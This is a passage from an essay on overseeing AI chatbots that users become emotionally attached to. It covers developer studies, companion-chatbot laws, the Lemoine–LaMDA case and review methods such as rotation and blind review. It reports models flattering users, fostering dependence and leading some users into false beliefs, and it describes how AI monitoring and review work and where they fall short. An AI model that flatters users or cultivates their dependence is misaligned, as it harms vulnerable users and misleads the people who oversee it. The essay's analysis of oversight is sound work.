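Professional rules deal with conflicts of interest. The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) allows dual relationships, in which a psychologist is also, say, a patient's neighbour or teacher, unless they are likely to impair the psychologist's judgement or exploit the patient. It bans sexual relationships with patients during therapy and for at least two years afterwards. Under the code, psychologists should also stop therapy when the patient no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit or is being harmed, and should normally prepare the patient first.

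Of these checks, outcome measurement transfers most easily to AI, because an app can collect reports of sleep or blood pressure as readily as a clinic can. But an alert is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it, and most people who confide in a general-purpose chatbot have no such person. Supervisors can't follow millions of conversations, but they can read a sample, and correcting a fault in a shared model helps all its users. The rule on dual relationships would apply to a companion that also recommends sponsored products, and a developer could follow it by keeping advertising out of personal conversations. Planned endings, in which a therapist works toward the point where the patient can leave, are the hardest to transfer because a company that sells subscriptions loses money when users leave.

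### What developers measure

OpenAI began studying its users' emotional attachment only after ChatGPT had become very popular. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, OpenAI researchers worked with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to survey more than 4,000 users and follow 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use caused those outcomes, since people who are already lonely may use ChatGPT more.

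In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its new models. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of weekly users show possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI's guidelines cover attachment that comes at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

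Such rare cases are hard to count. Suppose that 15 of 10,000 users are worryingly attached, and a detector catches 12 of them but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag about 112 people, of whom only 12 have the problem. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and says its estimates may change substantially.

The 0.15 per cent figure concerns the strength and kind of the bond, while OpenAI's other figures concern the model's conduct. In more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, automated graders judged 97 per cent of the October model's replies acceptable, compared with 50 per cent for the August version of GPT-5. Many users had found the August model cold, so a cool manner evidently did not ensure good answers to people who were becoming dependent. Clinicians who compared replies found 42 per cent fewer undesirable ones from the October model than from GPT-4o, but across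 all the sensitive conversations they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

A reply counts as good in these tests if, for example, it encourages a user who prefers AI over people to stay in touch with friends. This covers one part of trustworthiness, since a chatbot could pass and still give wrong information about a drug such as ibuprofen.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the bond and harm together. The Anthropic researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's Claude models from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or important personal decisions. Another Claude model rated each conversation for these risks and separately for attachment, from none to cases in which the user's sense of identity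 had become bound up with the AI. The researchers saw summaries rather than private messages.

A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in only 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risk of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8 per cent) than in those about software (under 1 per cent). The team also looked for signs that harm had happened, such as a user sending a message Claude had drafted and then writing "it wasn't me". They found signs that false beliefs had taken hold in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs of regretted actions in 0.018 per cent.

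Among conversations that carried a risk, those with stronger attachment more often showed signs of actual harm. Of the four warning signs the team rated, attachment and treating the AI as an authority had the strongest links with harm. This fits the susceptibility hypothesis, but it's only a correlation. A person in crisis may be more likely both to become attached and to adopt a false belief. Attached users may also be more likely to return and tell Claude what went wrong, which would make their harm easier to detect.

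Conversations that carried a risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had taken on false beliefs. The share was well below average where users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. Users' ratings therefore reflected only the harm they noticed. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it did little to encourage or discourage the risky conversations.

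Developers also publish guidance on how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models not to flatter users, and an October 2025 revision explicitly told them to respect users' relationships with other people. OpenAI reorganised the document a year later around five broad values, including honesty and human agency. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, rejects flattery and any reliance that the user would not endorse on reflection. For example, a person who asks for code may be happy never to learn to write it, but someone who relies on Claude for emotional support should have other support too. These documents set a standard for trustworthiness but don't measure whether models meet it. Tests such as those by Pulipaka and colleagues show that recent models still fall short.

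### What the law requires

Legislators have concentrated on companion chatbots and children. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. By default, operators must also remind users known to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

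From July 2027, operators must also report how often they referred users to crisis services. That number is hard to interpret because it could rise if more users are desperate, if the chatbot is making users worse, or if the operator has become better at recognising desperate users. Lawmakers replaced a requirement for outside audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some support as a result, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

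Other states have since gone further. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with companion chatbot laws by mid-2026. All twelve require reminders that the chatbot is not a person, but these may do little to weaken a bond, since people can feel cared for by a chatbot while knowing that it doesn't care. Oregon and Washington also regulate how chatbots keep people engaged (Gluck, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, 2026). According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, Washington restricts chatbots from forming romantic bonds with minors or asking them to spend money to keep the relationship going.

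New York's law of October 2026 addresses the bond most directly. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the law bars companies from offering minors a chatbot that builds emotional dependency, and that violations can cost up to $25,000. The state will also run a complaints website, which should provide some information about harm, but only harm that somebody has noticed. The law takes effect in January 2027 and requires companies to check users' ages, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

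The European Union's AI Act covers manipulation of people of any age. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. These bans require actual or likely harm, so a strong bond is not an offence in itself. They may be difficult to apply to a friendly chatbot, because a regulator would have to show that the technique changed the person's decision, and even controlled experiments have struggled to show that.

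California returned to outside checks in September 2026. Xinhua reports that chatbot developers must now publish yearly assessments of risks to children and submit their products to independent audits. Of these laws, this one comes closest to having someone other than the developer examine trustworthiness. But it covers child safety, so it would not help Tom find out whether his chatbot gives good advice about drugs.

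### Overseers who like the system

Auditors, safety researchers and engineers also talk to the systems they check. In 2021 Google asked its engineer Blake Lemoine to test whether its language model LaMDA produced discriminatory or hateful speech. Over months of conversation, in which they discussed religion and LaMDA's supposed fears, he became convinced that it was a person. He invited a lawyer to talk to LaMDA and took his evidence to Google's managers, who rejected it. In June 2022 he published an edited transcript, and Google dismissed him the following month for breaching confidentiality.

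Lemoine's evidence depended on how he talked to LaMDA. When a Washington Post reporter asked it whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered no. Lemoine told her she had been treating it like a robot, so it had behaved like one. If the system's answers varied with what the questioner seemed to expect, neither conversation was good evidence of what it was. The case doesn't prove that rapport caused his belief. He said he had reached it as a priest rather than as a scientist, and another person might have had the same conversations without being convinced. But he had become an advocate for a system he was supposed to test, and even if he had been right about LaMDA's nature, that wouldn't have shown whether its answers were reliable.

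Overseers can also come under pressure from other people's bonds with AI systems. When users campaigned to keep GPT-4o in August 2025, OpenAI restored it within days. That may have been fair to customers who had lost something they valued, but their attachment to GPT-4o didn't show whether it was good for them. OpenAI had made the same model too flattering four months earlier, which it blamed on having "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

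Staff who supervise AI agents may form a milder kind of attachment. Suppose an engineer at a hospital has worked with the same agent every day for six months. It is cheerful and remembers her projects, and its code usually works. She has to decide whether to let it change the hospital's drug database without approval. She has plenty of evidence about its code but almost none about how it handles drug records, and refusing may feel like insulting a colleague.

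### Rotation, blind review and records

Rotation means giving the decision to someone with no history with the system. The best evidence for it comes from a 2016 article in which Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 inspections of working conditions at companies' suppliers. Inspectors reported fewer violations when one of them had inspected the factory before. The finding is only suggestive for AI, because the inspectors weren't assigned at random and a factory manager can offer friendship or favours that an AI agent can't.

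Rotating overseers means losing some of what they have learned on the job. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy found in 2004 that fraudulent accounts were more likely in an audit firm's first three years with a client than later, and they found no sign that long relationships made fraud more likely. New auditors may not yet know what normal accounts look like for that client. A hospital that replaced its engineer every month would have the same difficulty.

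In a blind review, the reviewer doesn't know which system produced the work. A colleague could mix 50 of the agent's proposed changes to drug records with changes by pharmacists and another AI system, and remove names, greetings and explanations. The reviewer would check each change against the prescribing guidelines. She couldn't favour the agent without recognising its work, and a friendly tone couldn't influence her. However, someone has to prepare the material, and may remove something important along with the greetings. For example, a reviewer who saw only the final changes would not learn that the agent had flattered a doctor into approving a bad one.

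Judging from records partly solves this, because the reviewer reads what the system said and did without taking part. She can't steer the conversation towards what she hopes to find, as Lemoine may have done, and others can read the same record and disagree with her. But reading is slow. At the rate Sharma and colleagues found, someone who read 1,000 random conversations would have a 53 per cent chance of seeing at least one with a severe risk of false beliefs. For a 95 per cent chance, she would need to read about 3,900, which would take about 650 hours at ten minutes each.

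Developers use AI models to read conversations. Anthropic's rater came within one level of the human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. It also rated one conversation at a time, so it couldn't detect dependence that had built up over several months. Linking a person's conversations would show more, but it would intrude further on their privacy.

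Reviewers can also improve the performance they measure without helping the people it is meant to help. In a German trial described in *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence*, independent raters scored trainee therapists' skills and told them how to improve. The trainees became more competent by the raters' standard, but their patients' depression improved no more than other patients' did. A review of an AI system's records likewise needs some measure of what happened to the people the system advised.

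### What a stranger misses

Some overseers would object that their familiarity with a model makes them useful. Someone who has used a model for months knows how it usually answers and may notice a change that no test was designed to detect. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its model flatter users, supports them, since the expert testers who had doubts about it turned out to be right. In its account of the episode, the company promised to give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing.

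The objection is sound, but it applies mainly to an overseer's suspicions. Suppose an engineer who is fond of a system raises a concern about 30 per cent of faulty updates and 2 per cent of sound ones. Her concern is strong evidence of a fault, because she is 15 times as likely to raise one about a faulty update as about a sound one. Her silence offers little reassurance, because it is only about 1.4 times as likely for a sound update as for a faulty one. A stranger who raised concerns about 50 per cent of faulty updates and 20 per cent of sound ones would catch more of the faults. But each of his concerns would be much weaker evidence, because he would be only 2.5 times as likely to raise one about a faulty update.

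These rates are invented, and an overseer who disliked the system might show the opposite pattern. But they suggest a sensible division of work. The hospital should take the engineer seriously if she says her agent has been behaving oddly this week. If she says the agent is ready to change drug records by itself, someone who has never worked with it should check a sample of those changes first. The therapists who named three patients out of 550 knew their patients far better than any computer did, yet at least 37 of the patients they had not named got worse.
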